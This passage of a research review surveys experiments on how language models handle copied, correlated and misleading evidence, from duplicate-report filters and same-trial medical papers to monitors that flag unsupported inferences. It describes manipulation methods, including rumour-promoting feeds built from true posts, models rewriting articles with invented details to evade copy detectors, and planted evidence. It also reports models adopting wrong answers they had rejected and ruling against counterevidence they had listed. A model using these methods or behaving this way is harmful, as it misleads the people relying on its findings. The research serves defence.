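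A fixed rule that accepted any claim with three reports, without using a judge, did much worse. It accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because many true claims had just one report.

Three language models each rewrote 200 articles, and the detector, which compares wording, caught none of the rewrites. The researchers therefore added a test that compares the names, numbers and quotations in each report. If fewer than 40 per cent of these details in a later report were new, the software treated it as a copy. The test caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74 per cent when phi4 also invented new details to disguise its rewrites.

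The researchers then ran both detectors on real news articles into which they had inserted the claims. The table gives the percentage of lies that the small judges accepted when given every report and when given one per chain.

| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copies | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
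| Rewrites | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Two colluding sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The result for verbatim copies overstates how well the filter works, because the researchers had used the same detector to find those chains. The results for rewrites do not have this problem. They were better than in the simulation partly because the detector's misses were concentrated in a few articles, so the filter caught every copy of most lies.

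The filter lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points and Llama's by 10 points. Llama had been relying on repetition to accept both true and false claims, so with the filter it accepted fewer of each.

The test still misses most rewriting by people. The researchers found 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source, such as a news-agency story or an interview, but worded it differently. The test flagged only 17 per cent of them, because reporters who rework a story usually add names and figures of their own. It would probably miss Aldmere's press release for the same reason.

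Collusion is even harder to deal with, because two outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately needn't share any text, so removing copies doesn't help. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at the clues that journalists use, such as agency credits, ownership, publication timing and shared errors.

### Invented claims and small models

Invented claims are useful because no model can have learned the answers in training, but they also leave the model with little evidence besides the reports. The judges accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the acceptance rates show how much repetition influences the judges but are a poor measure of how well they detect lies.

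Reports had less influence on questions the judges could already answer. For false versions of familiar facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 7 to 24 per cent and Gemini Pro's from 6 to 16. The judges resisted genuine updates to familiar facts about as much. Research agents often search for information that the underlying model lacks, such as last year's leakage in Aldmere, so the invented claims may be closer to their work than the familiar ones. However, real web pages offer more clues than a one-sentence report, including bylines, credits and figures to compare.

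Most of the models tested are a weaker guide to how current agents behave. Those in *Whose Facts Win?* had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge that Metales and colleagues used, ran with the smallest reasoning budget that Google offers for it.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials on twelve older models and found that the models strongly discounted exact repetitions. Shao and colleagues found that two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave almost no extra weight to a copy or paraphrase. In that experiment, every copy carried the identification number of the report it repeated, information that web pages seldom provide.

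## Experiments that show a model which sources are related

In most experiments on repetition, the model has to infer that several reports share an origin. Metales and colleagues added a note that revealed the shared origin, but none of their four judges used it correctly. Other experiments have shown stronger models how the sources are related, through trial registration numbers, stated correlations or the way software packages the evidence. These experiments test whether models account for the dependence between sources when given this information.

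### Two papers from one trial

A clinical trial often produces a main report, then later analyses of subgroups, side effects or longer-term results. The later papers draw on the same patients, so careful reviewers of medical evidence count trials rather than papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

One case was the claim that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines in adults with episodic migraine. The evidence began with the main report of the STRIVE trial. A later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE, also supported the claim. The two STRIVE papers share a trial registration number, and ARISE has its own.

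In the recognition task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saw both further papers and had to pick the one that added independent evidence. It picked ARISE in all ten calls, five with the papers in each order. The aggregation task used fresh calls that did not include that answer. GPT-5.5 saw the first STRIVE report and only one further paper, judged how well the evidence as a whole supported the claim, and filled in a field for independent corroboration. When the further paper was the later STRIVE analysis, GPT-5.5 marked it as independent corroboration in all five calls.

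The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a class of kidney disease drugs. GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten recognition calls but gave the same-trial paper too much credit in all five aggregation replies. A small model, Qwen3-4B, also identified the independent trial every time and made the same mistake in the two cases where its aggregation replies passed the format checks. Two other small models, Gemma and Llama, were right in only five of ten recognition calls, the score a model would get by always picking the paper in the same position.

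GPT-5.5's fifteen errors came from three hand-picked claims, each tested five times. The repeated tests show that its answers were stable, but not how often it would err on medical claims in general.

The two tasks also had different instructions. The recognition prompt defined independent evidence and excluded follow-up reports and subgroup analyses of the same study. The aggregation prompt did not define independent corroboration, so GPT-5.5 may have used the field for any additional paper that agreed. If so, the experiment measures the model's default reading of "independent" more than a failure to use information it has. That default still matters, because someone who asks a research agent whether a drug works is unlikely to define independence first.

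A wrong mark in this field also doesn't show that the model's confidence rose too much. A later analysis can add real detail about a trial, so Krishna and colleagues treated the model's numerical support scores as secondary. Measuring the size of an error requires a task with a known right answer.

### Reports with a stated correlation

Shao and colleagues gave models such a task, with two sources and three reports from each. The exact posteriors for this setup appear earlier. Each source has its own, possibly mistaken, view of whether a fact is true, and each report passes on that view, sometimes with an error.

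The correlation depends on whether the errors come from the source or from the reports. At a correlation of 0, the source is always right and each report is wrong 35 per cent of the time, independently of the others, even though all three carry the same source label. At 0.3, the source is right about 75 per cent of the time and each report garbles it about 20 per cent of the time, much as the reporters did with the spokesman in the earlier example. At 1, the source is right 65 per cent of the time and every report repeats it exactly.

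The prompt included the prior probability of the fact, the error rates, the correlation and the source of every report, and the model had to give the probability that the fact was true. Each model answered 2,976 such problems, 744 at each of four correlations (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1).

Without further help, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact posterior on all but two of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all but one. Both models gave partly dependent reports the right partial credit, so they can do more than drop verbatim copies.

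Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model run with its thinking mode off, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every correlation. When the three reports were perfect copies of one source's view, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. Two open-weight models did worse, at 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the prior probability, so a wrong answer on a task like this doesn't always mean double counting.

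Success depended partly on how much the prompt disclosed. In an exploratory test, Shao and colleagues withheld the error rates and replaced the correlation with one of four verbal levels. Opus matched the exact posterior on 319 of 998 problems and Sol on 435, whereas both had matched it on all 998 when given the numbers. Nobody could calculate the exact figure from the words alone, so these misses aren't necessarily mistakes. Both models still gave less weight to the more dependent reports.

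Web pages contain far less information about shared sources than even the verbal version, which still stated which reports shared a source. An agent that reads five pages about Aldmere has to discover that four of them are rewrites of one press release, and then estimate how much each reporter added. Liu and colleagues prove that if the same text could have arisen in more than one way, no rule based only on the text can always recover where reports came from. For example, a sentence giving the 30 per cent figure looks the same whether the reporter phoned the regulator or copied the company. The near-perfect scores of Opus and Sol therefore show only that they can do the last step of an agent's job, which is to account for the dependence between reports in a calculation.

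### The price of counting each source once

Shao and colleagues tried to prevent double counting by instructing the model to count the earliest report from each source once and ignore that source's other reports. According to the earlier calculations, this rule is right only when the reports are perfect copies.

In the table, "error" is the average squared distance between a model's answer and the exact posterior. It equals the model's expected Brier score minus the best possible expected score. Without the instruction, Opus and Sol had practically zero error.

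| Correlation | Three agreeing reports are worth | Haiku counted them as | Haiku's error, no instruction | Haiku's error, with instruction | Opus's and Sol's error, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.6 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction on every problem, and their answers got worse wherever the reports were less than perfectly correlated. If a fact started at even odds and six independent reports supported it, they answered 0.78 instead of 0.98. Across all the problems with a correlation of 0, where the models had not needed help, the instruction added 0.044 to an unavoidable Brier score of 0.133, increasing the error by a third.

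The instruction made Haiku do worse when the correlation between reports was low and better when it was high. Haiku followed the instruction almost equally well in both cases, so compliance doesn't explain the difference. Without the instruction, Haiku over-counted the reports, which did little harm when they were nearly independent and a lot when they were copies.

An instruction can also help a model that hardly follows it, as happened with Luna. At a correlation of 0, Luna's error fell from 0.079 to 0.065, but it gave the instructed answer in only one of the 415 problems where that answer differed from the prior probability. The instruction seems to have moved Luna's answers away from the prior without getting it to apply the rule. An engineer who checked only compliance would have ranked Opus and Sol first and Luna last, although the instruction helped Luna most and Opus and Sol least.

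More than half of the error that the instruction added at a correlation of 0 came from using each source's earliest report, which may be the odd one out when the source's reports split two to one. Taking each source's majority view instead would reduce the expected error there from 0.045 to 0.019, and it would be better at every correlation below 1. Shao and colleagues calculated this but did not test the majority rule on the models. They did test a gentler note telling them that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm anywhere, but when the reports were copies, it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did.

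The medical study used an instruction closer to that note. It told the models to group papers by trial before judging, and said that several papers from one trial could add detail but not count as independent corroboration. Krishna and colleagues tried it on two further cases, about early treatment for HIV and a drug combination for lung cancer. GPT-5.5 had wrongly marked the same-trial paper as independent in four of five calls in each case. With the grouping instruction, it never made that error and still credited the independent trial every time.

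Qwen3-4B and Gemma still made the error in all five calls, so the instruction does not work for every model. The test also changed two things at once, since the grouping prompt both stated the rule and told the models to use study identifiers. In the kidney case, either the rule alone or a statement of how the two papers were related corrected GPT-5.5, but neither corrected Qwen.

### Record boundaries as a signal

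Software also gives a model implicit information about its sources. A search tool returns results as separate records, and a model may well treat each record as a separate source. The splitting and merging experiment described earlier suggests that models respond to the boundaries between records.

But extra records also add headers, labels and separators. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a control in which every prompt had six slots, with identical labels and the same total length, and the passages filled either one slot or four. Spreading the passages over four slots still raised the probability of the answer they supported in all 16 comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 13.3 percentage points, and four of the increases were small enough to be chance. Much of the original effect, which ranged from 9 to 33 points, probably came from the added headers, labels and separators.

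They then used the six slots to imitate a marketing campaign. For each of 48 pairs of fictional products, they wrote four short texts in different genres that restated three facts from one promotional brief. In a comparison set, the four texts drew on separate evidence, such as a laboratory test and service data. The table shows how many percentage points the favoured answer gained when the four texts were placed in separate slots instead of together in one.

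| Model | Four texts from one brief | Four texts from separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 | +5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | +3.0 |

If a model took the origin of the texts into account, presenting them in separate slots would give them no advantage in the first column. Three of the four models gave the single brief a substantial advantage when it was spread across slots, and that advantage was larger than the one they gave to evidence that really was separate.

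The models were more erratic than their averages suggest. Qwen3-8B's average of −4.3 points combines a gain of 41 points with the texts in one order and a loss of 50 with the order reversed. All four models are small, and their prompts did not explain what a slot meant. The results are a better guide to how fragile such models can be when weighing evidence than to the size of any particular bias. They give designers a reason not to let the accidental layout of search results stand in for a count of sources.

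### Answers that models had already rejected

GPT-5.5's behaviour on the trials raises the broader question of whether a correct judgement in one task carries over to the next. Kawada and Kellis studied this using answers instead of sources. They asked how a model's answer changes when a user or a tool proposes one, and whether the model can reject a proposed answer that it has recognised as wrong.

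Their evidence-integration law describes the change. Before the proposal arrives, the model has some probability for every possible answer. The proposal does two things: it weakens or strengthens the model's earlier preferences as a whole, and it adds a boost to the proposed answer. In symbols, let q(y) be the probability of answer y beforehand and p(y) its probability afterwards. Then:

p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × exp(φ(y))

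The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The prior weight w measures how much of its earlier preference the model keeps. The boost φ (phi) is zero for every answer except the proposed one, v. Comparing v with another answer y gives:

log [p(v) / p(y)] = w × log [q(v) / q(y)] + φ(v)

When the prior weight w is 1, this is Bayes' theorem in logarithms, with φ(v) as the log-likelihood ratio. A rational reader therefore has w = 1. Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models on arithmetic problems.

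In one example, a calculator returns 137 for the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is actually 127. Suppose a model favours 127 by 8 to 1 beforehand, and the calculator's result should multiply the odds of 137 by 4. A rational reader would still favour 127, by 2 to 1. With a prior weight of 0.4, the original 8 to 1 shrinks to about 2.3 to 1 (8^0.4), so the model favours 137 by about 1.7 to 1.

The models kept less of their own view when the number came from a tool than when it came from a user. They also accepted wrong answers more readily when they were already inclined to give them. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65 per cent of the time, but other, similar wrong answers only 6 per cent of the time. An agent that already leans towards the sensor explanation may likewise be easier to persuade with a page that agrees with it, although a list of numbers is very different from a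 causal story.

The law is an approximation. Some of the boost went to answers near the proposed one. Models also largely discounted an exact repeat, which the simple form of the law doesn't predict.

To test whether models use their own checks, Kawada and Kellis chose logic puzzles whose answers are much easier to check than to find. Each puzzle asks for a set of true and false values that satisfies every condition on a list, so anyone can check a proposed solution by going down the list. When twelve models could write out their working, eleven rejected at least 90 per cent of the wrong solutions, and the twelfth rejected 73 per cent.

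The models then had to solve the same puzzles after a user or tool had offered one of those wrong solutions. They adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the wrong solutions they had earlier rejected. Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every wrong solution, adopted them all. On physics and molecular biology problems the rate was 42 to 99 per cent, and it exceeded 80 per cent in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and problem type that gave enough data.

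The rejections and adoptions behind these rates took place in separate conversations, so a model solving the puzzle had no verdict in front of it. It could have checked the solution again, but most models seem not to have done so. On the science problems, they had up to 4,096 tokens for working, and ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. When they had to judge a logic solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. For most of the models, it is therefore misleading to say that they knew the answer was wrong and used it anyway.

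### Counterevidence in the judge's own list

A stricter test shows the model its own findings again. Xu (2026) ran this test in *Cherry-pick Override* on models that judge factual claims. Each model read a claim and a set of evidence, then returned one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient.

One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a caveat about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

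On 150 claims with that label, four newer judges gave a one-sided verdict 21 to 48 per cent of the time, even though the prompt included a warning against this and three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named the four verdicts, the rate was 59 to 64 per cent.

Xu then had each judge list the evidence for and against the claim, and gave it the list along with the original evidence before it chose a verdict. Many one-sided verdicts went against items that the judge had listed itself:

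| Judge | One-sided verdicts after listing | With opposing evidence on the judge's own list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 |

The typical list contained two opposing items, so they were not usually stray remarks. A separate test supported this. In a new conversation that didn't mention verdicts, Terra correctly labelled the evidence two-sided for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had originally given a one-sided verdict, and Sonnet did so for 28 of 45. They gave the same label to only about one in ten claims whose evidence was one-sided.

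Making the list reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four judges but corrected at best about half of the original errors. Much of Terra's improvement came from calling more evidence conflicting in general. For Terra, the list removed 17 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but added 11 false "conflicting" verdicts on claims with a clear answer.

However, ruling against some of the evidence isn't always a mistake. A judge who lists two weak objections and dismisses them may be weighing the evidence well, and "refutes" is a defensible verdict on masks and hypoxia. The count of errors depends entirely on the dataset's labels, which Xu tried and failed to validate. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims. One would have kept the "conflicting" label on three and the other on two, with no claim in common. The judges were also about as likely to give a one-sided verdict when the evidence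 was insufficient as when it conflicted, so they may be reluctant to give indecisive answers in general.

### When recognition reaches the answer

A model can evidently recognise that sources are related without acting on it, but several results suggest that this isn't a general failing. GPT-5.5 treated exact repeats and empty updates correctly in all 45 calls. It also ignored favourable results about the wrong group of patients, and registered results that challenged a claim, in every call that tested for these. When the prompt stated that papers from the same trial aren't independent, it applied the rule in all 20 calls on a case about septic shock. Opus and Sol used the stated correlations almost perfectly without being told to discount anything.

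How much a model reasons explains some of the differences. Gemma-4-31B adopted 45 per cent of wrong answers on certain science problems when it reasoned briefly and 21 per cent when it reasoned at length. Haiku's exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998 in a later run in which it was told not to show any reasoning. Xu turned the judges' reasoning off or down to a minimum, which may have made them look worse than they would in ordinary use. But the amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 was set to medium reasoning when it gave the second STRIVE paper too much credit.

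The type of answer a task requires probably matters too. Opus and Sol had to produce a probability from a set of numbers, and they couldn't do that properly without deciding how to treat the correlation. GPT-5.5 could produce a sensible overall verdict on erenumab without considering which trial each paper came from, and it applied the rule once the prompt raised the issue. This explanation fits the results, but it remains a guess because the studies used different models and tasks.

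If this is right, a research agent is most at risk when its question doesn't seem to be about sources. The councillor asked why Aldmere lost less water, and an agent can answer that fluently without checking whether its pages are independent. Its designer could have the agent sort the pages by origin, then give it the result before it writes. We don't yet know whether that would work, even for the clinical trials, because Krishna and colleagues never gave GPT-5.5 its own correct answers about the trials to use when judging the evidence.

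## Experiments that join true fragments into an unsupported claim

Experiments with copies and related trials can't detect an inferred link like the one in the Aldmere report, because that error can arise even when every source is accurate and none repeats another.

### True posts and a missing link

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues at the University of Liverpool published a direct test. They used tweets that other researchers had labelled, covering six news events of 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, the siege of a Sydney café and the Germanwings air crash. They took 4,950 tweets labelled as true or as not being rumours, and 1,090 rumours labelled as false or unverified. For each rumour, a language model selected and arranged material from the tweets into a short feed that made the rumour seem likely without stating it. The model had to keep every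 post consistent with the tweets, unlike an attacker who plants false documents.

Fourteen models then read the feeds. Each model first gave its main conclusion and its confidence in it, from 0 to 1. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the feed supported it. Every model did this five times for each rumour.

One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The feed's seven posts described the start of the attack, placed Merabet at the scene, mentioned a hashtag in his name and reported his death. For the rumour to be true, Merabet had to be there when the attack began and die in it, and nobody could have died before him. The posts supported the first two conditions but not the third. The model seems to have inferred the third from the order of the posts, since its explanation was "Timeline suggests early encounter".

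Merabet's presence at the start makes the rumour more likely. Twelve people died in the attack, so with no other information each had a 1 in 12 chance of being the first killed. An early encounter might raise Merabet's chance to 1 in 3, which would justify looking further but not reporting the claim as fact. The model accepted the claim in all five runs. But the gunmen shot Merabet in the street as they fled, after killing people inside the magazine's offices.

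Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours in more than 65 per cent of runs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of six models accepted the rumour. The last column counts only runs in which the model had also given its own first conclusion a confidence of at least 0.8.

| Model | All six events | Charlie Hebdo | Charlie Hebdo, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5 | 94.8 | 69.0 |
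| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7 | 76.9 | 47.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4 | 52.6 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5 | 81.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 79.9 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9 | 77.1 | 73.7 |

The confidence figures are harder to interpret than the acceptance rates because the models gave their confidence before seeing the rumour. They show that models were often sure of their reading of the feed, which may or may not have included the rumour.

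The feeds affected the models' answers. In a separate test on 158 of the rumours, three small models answered "true" in 57 to 89 per cent of readings with a feed, but in at most 5.5 per cent when the space for evidence was empty.

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had already reported nearly all of the same acceptance rates in January, so the November figures describe models from 2024 and 2025. The January paper concluded that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, but the evidence for this is thin. Asking two small models to reason step by step about the Charlie Hebdo feeds raised acceptance by a few percentage points. However, GPT-4.1 accepted fewer rumours than the smaller models in its family, and the newest Claude model accepted the fewest of all.

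### Five votes and a judge

Hu and colleagues tested two ways to catch such errors. When a rumour needed votes from at least three of a model's five runs, the system still accepted 59.6 to 75.0 per cent of rumours, depending on the model family. When another model read the feed and all five reports and acted as judge, it accepted 57.7 to 69.5 per cent.

The vote fails because the five reports are not independent. All five runs read the same feed and used the same model, so they were likely to fill the gap in the same way. The judge could have compared the reports with the original posts, but the reports also gave it five explanations to fill that gap. The only judge tested was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and a stronger model might well have done better.

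### Unsupported claims that may be true

The 1,090 rumours mix false claims with unverified ones, and the results don't separate them, so these acceptance rates don't show how often the models accepted a false claim. One rumour correctly described Michael Zehaf-Bibeau, the gunman who attacked the Canadian parliament in Ottawa, as a convert to Islam. The posts mentioned religious materials, a change in his behaviour and reports of a conversion. The model accepted the rumour in four of five runs, but the judge rejected it.

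The judge may still have been right to be cautious, given what it had read. A claim can be true even if the evidence at hand doesn't establish it. The Merabet claim was both unsupported and false, while the Ottawa claim was true and, at worst, poorly supported. An agent that reports guesses as findings will sometimes be correct, but its readers can't tell which findings to rely on.

The models also had to choose between "true" and "false". The lack of a "likely but unproven" option probably raised the acceptance rates.

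These figures are also not error rates for ordinary searching, because the feeds were designed to mislead. Acceptance depended heavily on how a feed was made, much as story order mattered for mock jurors. For the Charlie Hebdo rumours, feeds made with the full procedure led to 77.0 per cent acceptance, compared with 26.8 per cent for feeds made by a single model from one prompt. Even the weaker feeds were built to lead to a chosen conclusion. An agent that searches for "Aldmere water losses" gets pages that nobody arranged, though it can still favour pages that fit a story when it chooses what to read next.

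### Influence and support

Hu and colleagues tested whether misleading posts affect models differently from good evidence, since software could use such a difference to detect the error. They showed a model each post alone and measured how much the post changed the log-odds of answering "true", compared with showing no posts. They call this change the post's "belief pull".

Across six small models and 223 misleading feeds, deleting the post with the strongest pull changed a "true" verdict in 15.5 per cent of feeds, on average, compared with 4.8 per cent when a random other post was deleted. But inserting the strong posts into ordinary news feeds didn't consistently raise belief in the claim, so their influence depended on the story around them.

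The researchers then built artificial worlds in which they could check both whether a claim was true and whether the posts supported it. Each world is a network of things joined by a known relation, such as "came before" or "is inside". The posts establish that relation between two things only if a chain of posts connects them. For example, if one post says that the mill came before the bridge and another says that the bridge came before the church, together they establish that the mill came before the church.

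In these worlds, the researchers compared how much the posts in a feed varied in their pull. This spread distinguished misleading narratives from short, plain fragments with scores of 0.90 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It could not distinguish them from narratives that the same procedure made from randomly chosen fragments, with scores of 0.42 to 0.55.

Narratives that did establish their claims also produced a wide spread. A threshold that flagged 10 per cent of the plain fragments flagged 81 to 100 per cent of these sound narratives. The models could follow a valid chain, since they accepted the sound claims at least 96 per cent of the time, but their reactions didn't show whether a chain was valid. A post can change a model's answer because it is decisive evidence or because it prompts a guess, and distinguishing the two requires checking the evidence itself.

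### A monitor that withdraws inferred links

Hu and colleagues built a program called Grounded Monitor to make that check. A language model compares each post with the claim and gives it one of four labels:

- *Grounds*: if the post is accurate, the claim must be true.
- *Abductive*: the post makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it.
- *Undermines*: the post is evidence against the claim.
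- *Irrelevant*: the post has no bearing on the claim.

Suppose the claim is that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers are abductive links to the claim, while an official closure notice is a ground. The monitor removes every abductive link and checks whether any support remains. In the version tested, support remains if at least one post grounds the claim.

The monitor also measures how strongly a feed promotes the claim:

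salience = (grounds + abductive − undermines) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

It limits the result to between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if salience is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the claim. If four of the seven Merabet posts were abductive and the other three irrelevant, salience would be 4/4, or 1, and it would raise the alarm.

The monitor flagged 91.1 per cent of misleading feeds and only 4.4 per cent of feeds that showed random posts from the same event in chronological order. But that comparison is easy, because the random feeds weren't promoting anything. When the researchers used the same procedure to promote 80 true claims, the monitor found a grounding post in only 38.8 per cent of those feeds, so it would cast doubt on many true conclusions.

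Part of the reason is that the monitor checks posts one at a time. It would find no support for the claim that the mill came before the church, even though the two posts together prove it. Research reports contain many conclusions that depend on more than one source, so a research agent would need a version of the monitor that could check whole chains of evidence.

To test whether the monitor's alarm helps, the researchers gave four small models 158 rumours and the 80 true claims. A decision was correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. The monitor raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on feeds with real names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on new feeds that described the same events with fictional names.

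These gains look less impressive when compared with a model that never accepts a claim, which would be right about all 158 rumours and wrong about all 80 true claims, for an accuracy of 66.4 per cent. With the monitor, the four models reached 68.3 to 76.8 per cent on the fictional names and lower accuracy on the real ones. The monitored models could also give a new answer, "uncertain", and the alarm included an instruction to prefer it to "true". Without a test of that option alone, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from checking the evidence and how much from making it easier to withhold judgement.

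### Gaps that nobody arranged

Models also fill gaps when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions with reference notes that often covered only one or two of the parts. In one case, the notes said that migrants to Britain pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care, but didn't say what the surcharge covers. The notes therefore don't establish that healthcare is free for the whole family once the surcharge is paid, though a reader could easily infer it.

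Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71 per cent of the parts that the notes didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90 per cent. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the notes and to say what the notes didn't cover cut these rates to 0 and 6 per cent, so the models could evidently hold back when told to. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, since Mohammadi counted any claim that the notes didn't support.

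Even with the instruction, the models sometimes made a subtler error, which was to make a statement stronger than it was in the notes. For example, they turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into "No". A stricter judge found additions of this general kind in 17 and 19 per cent of the covered parts. The test had only 30 cases, all by one person, but the error matters for agents that condense pages into notes, since "may have helped" can become "helped" in a single step.

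Once a claim is in the notes, a model may stop questioning it. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives an example in which a passage doesn't say how many settlements the Normans controlled. When asked for the number, the model points out that it is missing. If the question instead says "given that" they controlled 12 settlements of 400 people, the model calculates a total of 4,800. On school mathematics problems, four models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to flag an unsupported premise when they could use it in the answer. Accepting the premise is partly reasonable, because "given that" normally invites the reader to do so. But an agent that reads "sensors cut losses" in its own notes has no better reason to accept that claim than the model had to accept the settlement figures.

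### Coincidences and irrelevant facts

The Aldmere sensors arrived before the losses fell, which could easily be a coincidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested whether models mistake coincidence for causation. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, recording whether each patient had received a treatment and whether they had recovered. Within each list, recovery was equally common with and without the treatment, for example 40 per cent in both groups. The list therefore gave no sign that the treatment worked, even though many patients had received it and recovered.

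On a scale from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), the median ratings were about 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 50 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Prior knowledge of real medicines can't explain these ratings, because invented treatments scored slightly higher, if anything. However, models may avoid the ends of a scale, and Carro and colleagues had no human participants for comparison. They also didn't ask the models to work through the numbers, so current models that count the four groups before answering might avoid the mistake.

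Extra text sometimes lowered models' confidence in another 2025 study. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on science, trivia and arithmetic questions with several kinds of evidence. When the evidence belonged to a different science question, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell from 85 to 71 per cent and its accuracy from 67 to 53 per cent. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 93 to 86 per cent. Irrelevant evidence shouldn't change confidence or accuracy. Text from an entirely different field did less harm, so the models were better at ignoring evidence that was obviously off the subject.

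Kim and colleagues also tried "coincidental" evidence, which reached the right answer for a bad reason, such as a guess or a vague memory. This evidence raised GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions from 73 to 88 per cent, while its confidence stayed at about 90. The model had evidently adopted many of the guesses, and its accuracy rose because every guess was right. In arithmetic, faulty working that ended in the right answer raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74 to 99 per cent, almost as high as sound working did, though GPT-4o became less confident.

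### Professional-looking evidence

Evidence can also look relevant without being informative. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days, a question close to a coin toss. The models could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know.

The models chose to answer 6.5 per cent of the time when given only the question, 14.8 per cent with two past prices, and 54.0 per cent with a full panel of market indicators. The rate fell to 3.5 per cent when the panel was about a different asset, so the models could disregard clearly irrelevant evidence.

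In a second experiment, Aggarwal tested whether the panel's content mattered. One version replaced six indicators with the same asset's figures from an earlier date, and another replaced every number on the panel. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models chose to answer.

| | Short panel | Full panel, real | Six indicators replaced | Every number replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
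| All 12 models | 24.5 | 37.6 | 38.3 | 36.8 |
| Three Claude models | 1.4 | 40.3 | 51.4 | 40.3 |

The wrong numbers were as persuasive as the right ones. However, the effect came almost entirely from Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Four other models never answered, three nearly always answered, and two responded only weakly, so the averages don't describe a typical model.

Choosing to answer is also a weak sign of overconfidence, because an answer of "52 per cent" conveys little more than declining to answer. The models' probabilities were on average 4.7 points from 50 without the panel and 7.7 points with it. Counting only answers at least 15 points from 50 lowers the answer rate with the full panel from 54.0 to 7.5 per cent. The panel mainly made the models give forecasts more often, and did much less to raise the confidence those forecasts expressed. Even so, the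 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always answering 50 per cent.

The models could recognise the problem when asked. They were almost always right on questions that the panel did answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. When Aggarwal told them to decide first whether the question was answerable, the rate with the full panel fell from 54.0 to 10.2 per cent. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6 per cent, and made some models more willing to answer.

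## Experiments that plant false evidence in an agent's search

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what the model read, but a research agent chooses what it reads. Each step from the first query to the final report can add an error or give the agent a chance to correct one.

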